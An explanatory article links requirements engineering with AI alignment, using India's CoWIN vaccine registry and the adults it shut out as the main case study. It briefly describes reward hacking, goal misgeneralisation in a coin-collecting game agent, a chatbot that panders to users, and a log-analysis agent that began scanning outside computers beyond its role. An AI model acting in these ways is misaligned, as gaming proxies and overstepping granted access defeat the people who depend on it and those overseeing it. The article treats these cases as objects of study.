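# Specifying Human-Centred Goals for AI Systems: Why Stated Requirements Miss Real Needs

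## What needs, requirements and objectives are

Specifying goals for an AI system means turning what people need into something a machine can act on, such as a written requirement, a number to maximise or an instruction in plain language. Two fields study how this goes wrong. Requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering, is the work of finding out what a system is for and writing that down. AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The two fields developed largely separately and have different names for what is often the same mistake, in which the builders deliver what somebody wrote down but the people who needed the system are no better off.

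The mistake matters more as AI takes over programming. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that once AI systems produce code quickly, the hard part shifts from how to build something to what exactly to build. A human programmer who finds a specification odd may ask the person who wrote it, while an AI system may build it without asking.

### From need to outcome

A need goes through several steps before a system affects people's lives. An online registry for vaccination appointments, simplified from the CoWIN system India used during the COVID-19 pandemic, illustrates these steps.

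| Step | What it is | In the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Need | What has to become true in people's lives for the system to have been worth building | Every adult who wants the vaccine gets it in time |
| Requirement | A statement of the need, as some person or document expresses it | "Every adult can get vaccinated" |
| Specification | A description of what the system itself must do, precise enough to build or test against | "Accept bookings by phone app" |
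| Measure | A quantity that people can count | Bookings per day |
| Objective | The quantity, rule or instruction that an AI system is trained or told to pursue | "Fill as many slots as possible" |
| Behaviour | What the system then does | It offers free slots to whoever opens the app |
| Outcome | What changes in people's lives | Adults who can use the app get a dose, and some others do not |

In everyday use, "requirement" means both the condition people want and the sentence that describes it. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) point out in *Superintelligence Safety* that even an international standard vocabulary for software engineering defines the word both ways. It helps to use "need" for the condition and "requirement" for the statement, because a statement can leave out some people, who still have needs even if nobody has voiced them. A measure often stands in for something that nobody can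 count directly, which makes it a proxy. Bookings, for example, are a proxy for protection against disease.

### The world, the machine and the argument between them

In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the clearest account of how a specification relates to a requirement. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood the basics better. They concluded, in her summary, that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

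By environment they mean the part of the world where people will feel the effects of the machine. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift. The customer wants the car to come when somebody presses a button. The software cannot move the car. It can switch a motor on and off and read some sensors, and it depends on facts about the lift for the rest, for example that the car rises when the motor runs with the right polarity and that it stops eight inches after the motor cuts out. A full argument for the lift therefore has three parts: the domain assumptions W (claims about the world that hold whatever the machine does), the specification S and the requirement R. They should stand in this relation:

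W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R follows by logic from W and S, with no further knowledge of the world. (Jackson writes E instead of W, and other authors write D.) The last condition is demanding because every fact about the world that the argument relies on has to appear in W, where somebody can check it.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer requires that nobody enters without paying and that anyone who has paid may enter. The software can sense a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot sense a person entering. It can rely instead on the facts that each entry requires a push first and that nobody can push a locked barrier. If the software keeps the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, pushes can never exceed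 coins and entries can never exceed pushes, so nobody enters without paying.

The requirement to let paying visitors in was more difficult. Jackson and Zave note that no machine can strictly fulfil it, since the queue, a police cordon or a visitor's own inability to push the barrier may keep her out. They settled for a weaker version, in which the machine will not prevent her entry. That seems sensible for a zoo. In a vaccination registry, the same change turns "every adult can get vaccinated" into "the app will not stop any adult from booking", which no longer covers an adult who owns no phone, even though nobody decided to exclude her.

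### Where the registry's argument breaks

For the registry, R is "every adult can get vaccinated" and S is "accept bookings by phone app". The unwritten W that connects them is "every adult can operate the app", though a complete W would also cover doses, staff and transport. The argument can fail at any of its three parts.

W may be false, in which case the app works exactly as specified but some adults still cannot book. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives an example from aviation. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so a control system should allow it only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense that directly, so a standard solution is to check whether the wheels are turning. In September 1993 a Lufthansa aircraft touched down very lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw, and the flight computer did not detect the landing. The pilot could not engage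 reverse thrust, the aircraft overran the runway and two people died, though there were other causes as well. Another of Easterbrook's examples is closer to the registry. A password system that works in an office fails in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them. Jackson adds that W has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and that human habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict. If clinics stop taking walk-in patients when the app launches, an adult who managed before may now be shut out.

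The stated requirements, R, may be incomplete. "Every adult can get vaccinated" doesn't include a date, so a registry that offers someone a slot after the wave of infection has passed still satisfies it. It also doesn't mention second doses. The specification gap is the difference between the requirements people stated and those that must hold for the need to be met.

S may also fail to deliver R even when W holds. Suppose every adult can operate the app. "Accept bookings" still allows the software to give one slot to two people. If it does, one of them will go home without a dose.

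In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the scheme to machine learning, where engineers do not write down the system's behaviour and the assumptions about the world are contained in the training data, mostly unexamined. They treat each failure as evidence that the assumptions are incomplete, the requirements underspecified or unrealistic, or the specification inadequate. In a driving simulator, they varied the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction of crossing, and found scenarios in which an automatic braking system did not brake properly, including some with small children. Their repairs include changing the system, restating the requirement and narrowing the stated conditions of use, for instance to exclude extreme fog. Narrowing the conditions deserves some suspicion, because it makes the logic valid again without protecting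 pedestrians in the fog. A ministry could similarly repair its registry only on paper by declaring that the app is for adults with smartphones.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that meeting the specification serves the need. In Easterbrook's account, verification includes both testing the program against the specification (S) and confirming that S achieves the requirements (R), given the facts about the world (W), while validation means finding out whether the builders discovered all the relevant requirements and facts. A team can in principle automate verification if it writes everything down precisely enough, but validation depends on judgement, because people may disagree about what is true of the world or what the real requirements are.

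This explains how a registry can pass every test and still miss people. The testers confirm that each tap on the "book" button stores a booking, and they may even prove that R follows from S and W. These results are correct, but they don't show whether every adult can operate the app, because verification assumes that W is true.

AI safety researchers use "verification" and "validation" this way too, and consider validation harder, especially when judging how a system will affect a whole society. A chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of may learn to pander to their opinions, and it would still meet the requirement that users approve of its answers.

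### Three ways of being unable to use an app

"Every adult can operate the app" combines three claims: each adult has a suitable device with a connection, knows how to use it, and can perceive and operate this particular interface. Digital exclusion is the general term for lacking any of these, and one person may lack all three.

The figures on devices and connections are fairly good. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet and that 2 billion remain offline. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang, 2026), a news report on the same release, adds that about 97 percent of people live within reach of at least a 3G signal, so lack of coverage alone cannot explain why most of those 2 billion are offline. It also reports that 84 percent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone worldwide, compared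 with 57 percent in low-income countries, where only 32 percent of people use the internet. The last two percentages cover slightly different populations, and many of the phones may be basic models that cannot run apps. Still, many people seem to own a phone but stay offline, and the totals do not show how much of this is due to cost, skill or something else.

For a registry, the reason matters because the remedies differ. A person without a device needs one, or a way to book without one, such as a telephone line or a desk at the clinic. Someone who has a smartphone but cannot work it needs a helper, some teaching or a much simpler procedure. A blind man may use his phone expertly with a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, and still be unable to book because the buttons carry no text for it to read. Lessons would not help him; the developers have to fix the interface's accessibility,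 which is how far people with disabilities can perceive, operate and understand it.

Jackson and Zave's scheme helps to show who can act. The interface belongs to the machine, so better software can make that part of W true. Whether people own phones is a fact about the world that no version of the app will change. When no machine can satisfy the requirement in the world as it stands, Jackson calls the case "environment engineering" and regards it as outside software development proper. A staffed booking desk is an example, and a team hired only to build an app may never consider one.

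### Misaligned objectives as a requirements problem

Researchers on AI alignment have long worried about systems that competently pursue a badly stated goal. The usual examples are King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and an imagined superintelligence (an AI system far more able than any human) that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. Kaindl and Ferdigg argued in 2019 that these are requirements problems, and that as far as they knew nobody had pointed this out. The goals are ambiguous and incomplete, which are faults requirements engineers deal with every day. Writing the goal in formal logic would reduce the ambiguity, but somebody would still have to tie the symbol for "paperclip" to actual paperclips. Kaindl and Ferdigg saw no general solution to incompleteness.

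That short position paper reports no experiments and concerns a hypothetical machine, but its argument does not depend on superintelligence. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem for learning systems in general as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. The proxy includes both the rule that scores errors and the mix of situations on which the system is scored. In the paper's example, people want a self-driving car to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula, so engineers may train it to imitate human drivers. A model that predicts human steering slightly better on wide roads but handles rare hazards much worse can still get a better average score. If a booking system were trained on past bookings, adults who cannot use the app would be missing from the data entirely,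 and fitting the model more closely to that data would not correct the omission. Systems can also exploit flaws in a proxy to score well in ways nobody intended, which is known as reward hacking.

Kaindl and Ferdigg acknowledged that their argument is limited because requirements theory deals with the goals of the people who want a system, while an AI system might form goals itself. A related problem already occurs in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed that a system can learn to pursue an undesired goal even when its specification is correct. The standard example, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses, is an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Superintelligent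 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states that the agent received the reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the reward was correct and rewording the goal would not have helped.

This is called goal misgeneralisation. When the stated goal is itself a poor proxy for what people want, the failure is called goal misspecification, and this is where people's needs get lost as they are turned into objectives. A system may suffer from both. The distinction is also a little blurred, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the training situations as part of the proxy, and on that view those unvarying coin levels could be called a bad proxy. In practice, the question is whether a perfect statement of the goal would have prevented the failure.

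### Whose goals

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two ways an AI system can be aligned with what people want. It has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that builds and controls it, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference is that social alignment accounts for externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

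In one imaginary example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. The same code could be a failure of either direct or social alignment, depending on what Mark wants. If he is dismayed by the polarisation, the system isn't doing what he wants because he gave it too narrow a goal, and the failure is one of direct alignment. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is social.

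Direct and social alignment need different remedies. Direct alignment can fail when operators misjudge what they want, when they convey it badly, or when the system carries it out wrongly, and operators have their own reasons to fix these failures. Social alignment usually needs outside pressure from norms, laws or markets, and it is harder to define. Korinek and Balwit concede that there is no general way to combine many people's preferences into one consistent ranking, so they ask only that a system not contradict choices a society broadly agrees on. In most places, these would probably include ensuring that no adult misses a vaccine for lack of a smartphone.

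The kind of failure the registry represents depends on what the health ministry wanted. If it wanted every adult vaccinated, the app has not achieved that, and the ministry will want to change it on learning of the missing adults. If it mainly wanted short queues and tidy records, the app may be working very well for that purpose. In both cases, an adult who cannot open the app is not the operator, did not write the instruction and does not appear in the booking data, so her needs will be considered only if somebody looks for her.

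## India's online vaccination registry and the people it missed

India launched CoWIN on 16 January 2021, the first day of its COVID-19 vaccination campaign, to register people, book their appointments and record their doses. It was ordinary software, not trained on data, and had no way to guess what the health ministry wanted. It applied its rule as written, and for some weeks that rule shut out adults whom the government meant to vaccinate.

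The best record of the case is the Supreme Court of India's *In Re*, an order of 31 May 2021. The court had opened the proceedings on its own initiative in April, during the country's second wave, to examine the government's handling of the pandemic. Most of the order is about the price and supply of vaccines, but the last part is about people who could not use the booking system.

### The rule and the reasons for it

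India opened vaccination first to health workers and other frontline workers, then in March to people over 60 and those over 45 with certain illnesses, and in April to everyone over 45. People in these groups could go to a centre without an appointment, and staff would register them there. On 1 May the government opened vaccination to people aged 18 to 44, but required only this group to register and book an appointment online.

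The government told the court that it could not allow walk-ins for this group because doses were scarce and it feared overcrowding at the centres. It said that online booking would limit crowds and help track who was due a second dose, and that it might reconsider walk-ins when supplies improved. People over 45 could still walk in at separate centres because those centres had not been overcrowded so far.

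Senior lawyers appointed to assist the court estimated that the younger group numbered 590 million people and would need about 1.22 billion doses, but India's two existing manufacturers could make fewer than 100 million a month. Most younger adults would have to wait under any rule, so the rule mainly affected who went first. CoWIN gave slots to whoever booked first, and the lawyers pointed out that it had no way to prioritise people with disabilities or other illnesses.

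The government also described options for people who could not book for themselves. One mobile number could register four people. The government claimed that every village council had a Common Service Centre, a local office where people could get help registering online. People could also ask family, friends or non-governmental organisations for help. District officials could arrange bulk registration for homeless people and similar groups who lacked identity papers.

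### The court's evidence

To test these answers, the Supreme Court of India turned to official statistics. A national household survey from 2017–18 gave these approximate figures:

| | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Households with a computer | 4% | 23% |
| Households with internet access | 15% | 42% |
| People aged 15 to 29 who could operate a computer | 24% | 56% |
| People aged 15 to 29 who had used the internet in the past 30 days | 25% | 58% |

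The court also cited figures from the telecoms regulator. Fewer than half of India's 1.3 billion people had a mobile data subscription, and the cheapest data plan cost 4 to 5 percent of the monthly income of someone below the poverty line.

The household survey was about three years old by 2021 and probably understates how many people could get online. *India's reliance on a vaccine app is hindering its push for herd* (Mukherji, 2021) cites an estimate by the telecoms company Ericsson that just over half of Indians owned a smartphone, while only 11 percent owned a personal computer. Ownership may well have been higher among adults under 45, but no plausible correction would make it true that everyone aged 18 to 44 could book online.

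The service centres were supposed to fill the gap. Of 253,134 village councils, 240,792 had at least one registered centre. The court concluded that approximately 13,000 had none, though its own figures give 12,342, or about 5 percent, so the government had slightly overstated its coverage. The more serious objection was that slots were so hard to get that villagers would have to keep returning to the service centre to check for one, and the crowds the government feared might gather there. Even people who were comfortable online were struggling to find slots, so the court doubted that most of the population could rely on friends or charities to find one for them.

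The judges also expected that the shortage and the booking rule would together let better-off people take nearly all the doses at first, both free and paid. People who could afford a private hospital would take free doses too because doses were hard to find, and some would travel to remote villages to get them. A dose delivered to a village clinic might therefore go to someone from a city who had refreshed the booking page at the right moment.

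The judges concluded that a policy relying exclusively on a digital portal could not achieve universal immunisation and that marginalised people would suffer most. They warned of serious implications for the rights to equality and health and told the government to respond, but they did not strike the rule down. The order's harshest words, "arbitrary and irrational", were about making younger adults pay for vaccines that older people got free from the central government. In 2025 the court went further and treated digital access as part of the right to life.

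### Barriers for blind users

The court also listed what stood in the way of blind and partially sighted users:

- The site had no audio or text alternative to its captcha, the puzzle that checks whether a user is human.
- Its seven filters, for things such as age group and type of vaccine, were not accessible.
- A blind user could find out how many slots were free but not on which day, because the column headings were not linked to the cells below them.
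- Users could not navigate the site by keyboard.
- The site could log people out automatically before they had finished.
- Its colours did not follow accessibility standards for contrast.

The court specified fixes for several of these problems, such as replacing the filters with a drop-down list, linking the table headings properly and allowing more time before the logout. It also asked for a disability audit of CoWIN and for versions in regional languages.

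It also proposed changes beyond the software. The government could set aside some centres where younger adults could register on site, perhaps giving priority to those with illnesses, disabilities or other disadvantages, or reserve a daily quota of on-site places. It could also let people vouch for their own age, since some might hesitate to approach a state authority to register.

### From online booking to walk-ins

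The government had already begun to loosen the rule on 24 May, when it announced on-site registration for people aged 18 to 44. The Quint's *On-Site Registration for 18-44 Group on CoWIN Opens for Govt CVCs* reports that the decision followed representations from the states. In a statement quoted by the Daily Excelsior, the health ministry conceded that people without internet or phones "may still have limited access for vaccination". The court found the change narrow. Each state had to opt in, private centres were excluded, and government centres could register people on the spot only to use up doses left by people who missed appointments they had booked online.

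The Ministry of External Affairs (2021) circulated a briefing of 8 June that promised on-site registration at all government and private centres. A week later, the Press Information Bureau announced in *PIB'S BULLETIN ON COVID-19* (2021) that online registration was not mandatory and that anyone aged 18 or over could walk in. The strict rule had lasted a little over three weeks, and the looser one about three more.

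Walking in was still less reliable than booking because, as Mukherji reported in July, only a CoWIN booking reserved a dose, and a centre might have none left for walk-in patients. Staff still had to enter each of these patients into CoWIN, which was hard at temporary camps with a poor connection. Arvind Kumar, a cab driver in Delhi, had not been vaccinated because he did not know how to download the app and was driving all day. Some of his friends could perhaps have registered him, but none had got around to it. By then he could have gone to a centre without booking, but he might have lost working hours only to find no doses left.

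Many people were unsure how to register for vaccination. *Perception of Availability, Accessibility, and Affordability of COVID-19 Vaccines and Hesitancy*, a survey in India, found that 31 percent of respondents at primary health centres did not know how to enrol. It also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 63 percent of rural respondents did not know how to register on CoWIN.

### What the walk-in figures can show

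*Anyone can walk in for on-site Co-WIN booking, vaccination* (The Pioneer, 2021) quotes figures that the health ministry published on 15 June to rebut what it called myths about vaccination in rural areas. By 13 June, CoWIN held 283.6 million registrations, of which staff had made 164.5 million (58 percent) on site. Of the 248.4 million doses recorded, 198.4 million (about 80 percent) had gone to walk-ins. The ministry presented these figures as evidence of equitable access in rural areas.

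The figures show that most people vaccinated in those five months had not needed an online appointment. But they are very weak evidence about people aged 18 to 44, because they combine all ages, and older people had been walking in for months. According to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *COVID-19 Vaccination Update- Day 129* (2021), the younger group had received 11.9 million first doses by 24 May, when the strict rule ended. Those doses made up 6 percent of all the doses India had given and reached about 2 percent of the 590 million people in the group.

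The 80 percent figure does not show how many people aged 18 to 44 got their doses by walking in. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *COVID-19 Vaccination Update- Day 152* (2021) puts this group's total at 48.2 million doses by 16 June, so it can have had no more than that by 13 June. At least 200.2 million of the 248.4 million doses given by 13 June must then have gone to older people and to health and frontline workers, whom the ministry counted separately. That is more than all 198.4 million walk-in doses, so the ministry could have reported the same 80 percent even if nobody aged 18 to 44 had ever walked in, although some surely did after 24 May.

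A second problem is that both percentages count only people who registered or received a dose, so they leave out adults who gave up before doing either.

The government nevertheless used updated versions of these figures in its reply to the court on 26 June. According to DT Next's *No question of anyone being left out in Covid vaccination*, the government denied that the digital divide had left anyone out. It also told the court that anyone over 18 had been able to walk into any centre since 23 May, a much broader reading of the change than the court's. It reported that 231.2 million of the 296.8 million doses given by 23 June (78 percent) had gone to walk-ins.

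Subtracting the earlier figures from these shows that about 68 percent of new doses between 13 and 23 June went to walk-ins. People aged 18 to 44 were by then receiving most of the doses, roughly two in three on 16 June. If that share held over the ten days, older people and health workers received too few doses to account for all the walk-ins, so millions of younger adults must have walked in once they could. Many of them may have owned smartphones and found walking in easier, but evidently a lot of people in this age group wanted the option that the government had closed to them in May.

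Comparisons between places are consistent with the court's fears but don't prove them. In an analysis published by the Deccan Herald, Reuters journalists found that nine cities gave 16 percent more doses in the first four weeks of May than 114 poor rural districts with twice as many people. They attributed this to the sale of vaccines through private hospitals, which are concentrated in cities. The ministry called reports of inequity inaccurate and speculative. Agarwal and Naha (2023), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Coverage in India*, found lower first-dose rates in more rural and less literate districts after vaccination opened to all adults in May. They suggest CoWIN may partly explain the link with literacy, since it required a smartphone, an internet connection and, at the time, English. However, their regressions also show a link with literacy in an earlier phase, before anyone had to book online.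 Other possible explanations are fear of the vaccine in villages and distribution that favoured cities, and Agarwal and Naha warn against treating any of these links as causal.

### The gender gap

By early July 2021, 846 women had received a first dose for every 1,000 men who had, according to Sarojini Nadimpally, a public health researcher whom Mukherji interviewed. Only 38 percent of Indian women owned a smartphone, and Mukherji suggests that unequal access to technology "may be one factor" in the gap.

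The evidence supports little more than that. The ratio covers all ages, including people over 45 who never had to book online, and means that women made up about 46 percent of those with a first dose. On 21 June, when any adult could walk in, women were again 46 percent of the people vaccinated, according to a Press Information Bureau briefing (2021). One day is a small sample, but if online booking had been the main cause of the gap, the women's share would probably have been higher once walk-ins were open to all.

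Other causes are well documented. India approved the vaccines for pregnant women only on 2 July. For *The supply is there*, Diamond-Smith, Sharma and colleagues (2022) surveyed 300 pregnant or breastfeeding women that November, most of them from rural northern India. Only about a third had been vaccinated. Some said health workers had turned them away because they were pregnant, and others said relatives restricted what they could do. The researchers recruited all the women through WhatsApp groups, so the lack of a phone cannot explain these cases.

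The gap later narrowed. By the end of November, men had received 51 percent of all doses and women 49 percent, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India. Walk-in vaccination had been available for months by then and pregnant women had become eligible, but the totals do not show how much each change narrowed the gap.

### Online booking in South Korea

None of these Indian figures compares people who could book online with similar people who could not. A small South Korean study comes closer because its participants reported whether they had booked. Clinics there offered leftover doses for same-day booking through the map services of Naver and Kakao, two internet companies. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Public’s Experience with an Online Reservation System for Residual COVID-19 Vaccines*, surveyed 620 adults in July and August 2021. About 43 percent of respondents in their thirties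 had booked a leftover dose online, compared with 8 percent of those in their sixties. About 40 percent of college graduates had done so, compared with 28 percent of the less educated group.

The age difference should be interpreted with caution. Only 36 respondents were in their sixties, so the 8 percent represents three people, and the survey excluded anyone over 65. Some older respondents may not have needed a leftover dose, since nearly a fifth of all those who had not booked were already vaccinated.

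A more telling result is that 26 percent of the 387 people who had not booked did not know how. All of them could use the internet, since they belonged to an online survey panel and had just completed a web questionnaire. People who can use a phone or a computer do not necessarily know how to use a particular booking service, and a sample that included people who are offline would probably have done worse. Respondents also complained that the doses went almost at once and that they had to click "at the speed of light", and some wanted limits on software that clicks automatically. This race was an additional route to a vaccine in South Korea, but younger adults in India in May 2021 had no alternative to a similar one.

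### The false assumption and the deliberate trade-offs

In Jackson and Zave's scheme, the step from "accept online bookings" to "every adult can get vaccinated" depends on a domain assumption. The government's answers to the court imply that it assumed everyone could either book online or find somebody to do it for them, soon enough to compete for a slot. This is less obviously wrong than assuming that every younger adult had a phone, which the government never did, but it was still false. Some villages had no service centre, and where there was one, its staff could not add slots. Friends who are able to help may also never get around to it, as Kumar found.

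The rule probably delayed vaccination for most of the people it affected. CoWIN's dashboard showed that 94.8 percent of India had received at least one dose by September 2023, according to *Vaccination coverage against COVID-19 among rural population in Haryana, India*, so the rule cannot have left very many people permanently unvaccinated. But the strict rule applied during the second wave, when people needed protection quickly.

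The government accepted some of the harm knowingly, so better knowledge of the world would not have solved the whole problem. On 30 April, the day before the rule took effect, the court had warned, as quoted by LiveLaw, that compulsory registration would "deprive a large class of citizens of vaccination" unless there was some provision for people without digital access. The government kept the rule and defended it, giving up some access for people without devices or skills in exchange for orderly centres and reliable records. That was not an absurd choice during a deadly wave, since a crowd outside a clinic could spread the virus.

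Still, the government's reasons support requiring appointments more than requiring people to book them online. A telephone line or a daily quota of on-site places would also have limited the crowds, and staff were already recording doses for walk-in patients over 45. These alternatives take staff and money, and the order contains no estimate of how much.

The government made another such choice in June, when it refused to vaccinate disabled people at home. According to Bar and Bench, it cited the risk of vaccines getting too warm, wasted doses and delays, and instead offered temporary centres closer to people's homes. By 23 June these centres had vaccinated 3.9 million people, including people without disabilities.

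The faults that kept blind users out do not seem to reflect a trade-off, since keyboard support and an audio captcha would not have used up doses or drawn crowds. The government's reported replies contain no argument for leaving these features out. In its June reply, the government told the court that it had already taken several measures to improve access for blind users and that CoWIN now worked in 12 languages.

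## Finding out what people need before anything is written down

Elicitation means finding out what people need, both before and while a team builds a system. Verification will not recover needs that elicitation misses. Elicitation has five parts, which overlap in practice. The team identifies who the system will affect, learns how those people live and work, draws out their needs, records those needs, and resolves conflicts between them. A need can be lost at any of these points.

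### Where needs drop out

Suppose a health ministry wants to know what adults need from a vaccination registry and puts a survey on the registry's website. Only people who can already open the site will see it. If 60 adults in 100 can, and 54 of those find booking easy, the survey result will be 90 percent, when the figure for all adults is 54 percent. More responses would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 54 percent. To reach the other 40, the ministry would have to ask at clinics or go door to door, and it will do so only if somebody has listed those adults among the people the registry affects.

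Even people who are consulted may leave out what they take for granted. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use the term "unknown knowns" for knowledge that a person has but does not share with the requirements engineer. A cab driver might ask for a simpler app and never mention that he is driving whenever new slots appear. An interviewer who rode with him for a morning would probably notice this.

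Others know something is wrong but cannot describe the problem. "The site doesn't work" could mean a dropped connection, an unreadable captcha or an early logout. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) suggests that this may be harder for people with little technical knowledge. It proposes using a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to help them turn what they want into a "user story", a short structured statement that developers can work from.

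Some people have stopped expecting anything better. A blind woman who has come across hundreds of captchas without audio may ask her son to book for her, and sincerely say in a survey that she is satisfied. Philosophers call it an "adaptive preference" when someone comes to want only what seems possible.

Recording a stated need can weaken it. A villager says that she can book only if a worker at the clinic does it for her, the interviewer writes "prefers assisted booking", and the ministry adds it to a list of features for later. When needs conflict, somebody then decides which ones give way, as when the Indian government put orderly centres ahead of adults who could not book online. People who are absent from such a decision cannot object to it, so somebody has to argue for them.

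### What AI teams did before 2023

Two studies from 2023 looked at how AI projects find out what people need before anything is written down. Both describe projects from before most teams built on large language models, so they are not a guide to current practice.

The first study, *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023), surveyed practitioners online. Sixty-five people agreed to take part and 29 finished. Only three of the 29 had worked in requirements roles, while 16 were researchers, most of whom had other roles as well. The survey listed eleven problems and asked respondents which ones they faced when specifying requirements for AI systems. Seventeen chose the difficulty of knowing what AI models can and cannot do. Inclusive design and non-functional requirements (qualities such as fairness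 and transparency) drew the least interest.

The question was about difficulties these practitioners had met, so their answers do not show whether they cared about inclusion. A team that never tries to include disabled users will not have trouble doing it. Other answers are slightly more direct evidence. Only ten of the 29 selected reducing bias in the choice of data as something that requirements work does or should address, and only six specified ethical requirements in their projects. The paper concludes that requirements work should cover every human-centred guideline on its list, on the very weak grounds that at least one participant had selected each of them.

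The second study examined one phone app, which reminds people with type 2 diabetes to get up and move. Ahmad and colleagues went through a catalogue of human-centred requirements with the project manager, a software engineer and a data scientist. The app was already in the late stages of development, and the team had not considered most of these requirements when building it. In later interviews, which the data scientist could not attend, the researchers heard that the team had to reconsider most of the user needs after seeing them laid out in diagrams.

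One omission concerned the app's errors. The app can remind someone who is already on their feet, or fail to remind someone who has been sitting too long. Before starting, the team had not discussed which error was worse. When the researchers asked, the project manager judged that false reminders were worse because they would irritate users, who would not notice a missed one. The data scientist had been optimising overall accuracy, which weights both errors equally and can be high simply because most of the data was of people sitting. No patients took part in the study, and some might well have accepted unnecessary reminders to avoid missing one that mattered to their health.

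Developers' discussions give a similar impression. In *How are Diverse End-user Human-centric Issues Discussed on GitHub?*, Khalajzadeh, Shahin and colleagues (2022) classified 1,244 comments from six software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. Of these, 23 (1.85 percent) concerned inclusiveness and 12 (just under 1 percent) concerned accessibility. The researchers did not count technical topics such as performance, so these shares have no baseline for comparison. Four of the six projects were COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. One comment on the German app, made after its release, reported that many people were angry with the government because the app did not work on older Android phones.

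### Requirements that appear once the system runs

More recent teams often expect to learn what they need from the running system. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States who work on AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. From the interviews they built a theory called BARD (Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery), in which a team scopes a vague need, builds a first version, judges how it behaves, revises its requirements, and repeats the cycle. Because an agent may behave differently each time it runs, the team cannot fix an exact output in advance and check it once, so its requirements gradually become criteria for acceptable behaviour.

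Much of this happens in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a model before a user types anything. Participants who commented on the theory stressed that the prompt often replaces a separate specification and serves as the main requirements document. This saves work, but it means nobody can check the specification against a separate set of requirements. An agent that follows the prompt perfectly meets every written requirement, even if the prompt's author forgot about people without smartphones.

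Teams discover some forgotten requirements through failures. One team reviewed its agent's mistakes, added a requirement against unfounded confidence, and delayed the release. In another case, an agent meant to analyse logs took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside computers, so an engineer proposed a hard rewrite of its prompt.

Teams can learn this way only if somebody sees the failure. An adult who cannot open the booking app leaves no log for the team to review, and a test set will not include her unless its author thought of her. One interviewee said that a language model often generates his team's test set. Another said that the client has the final say on whether the agent is good enough, and the client may not be a user. Cannavale and colleagues interviewed only people who build agents, recruited mostly through contacts, referrals and LinkedIn.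 Their theory describes how teams work, but they did not measure whether the results serve users better. Not every project follows the loop either, since the team on one small project settled the requirements at the start and they held up.

Researchers have given this stage relatively little attention. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that requirements work made up the smallest share of the contributions and testing the largest.

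### Observation, participation and inclusive personas

Field observation is the most direct way to learn about people who will not fill in a survey. In contextual inquiry, one form of field observation, a researcher watches people do a task in their usual surroundings and asks questions as they go. This takes travel, time and the trust of the people observed. *Elicitron* (Ataei, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2006 study in which designers used contextual inquiry and photo diaries with disabled people to find latent needs, which are hard to uncover because people may not be aware of them. Researchers can count the needs such methods find, but it is hard to measure how well the methods work because nobody has a complete list of the needs there were to find.

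An easier substitute is to have designers or ordinary users imitate a disability, for instance by wearing a blindfold to limit their sight or oven mitts to limit their dexterity. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) summarises the criticism that participants may mistake this brief approximation for lived experience, and that the exercise can lower their opinion of what disabled people can do. Wearing a blindfold for ten minutes shows someone what it is like to lose her sight suddenly, but not what it is like to use a screen reader after years of practice.

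Participatory design goes further than observation because the people affected help decide what to build. It requires accessible meetings, usually some payment, and a team willing to change its plans. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that participatory methods often take a lot of resources and are difficult to scale. They still recommend these methods, though their own study interviewed ten caregivers and professionals rather than people with Down syndrome. They argue that caregivers can report reliably when somebody cannot give feedback directly. That seems reasonable as a fallback, but a caregiver who finds an app convenient may not think to ask for a version that her adult son could use alone.

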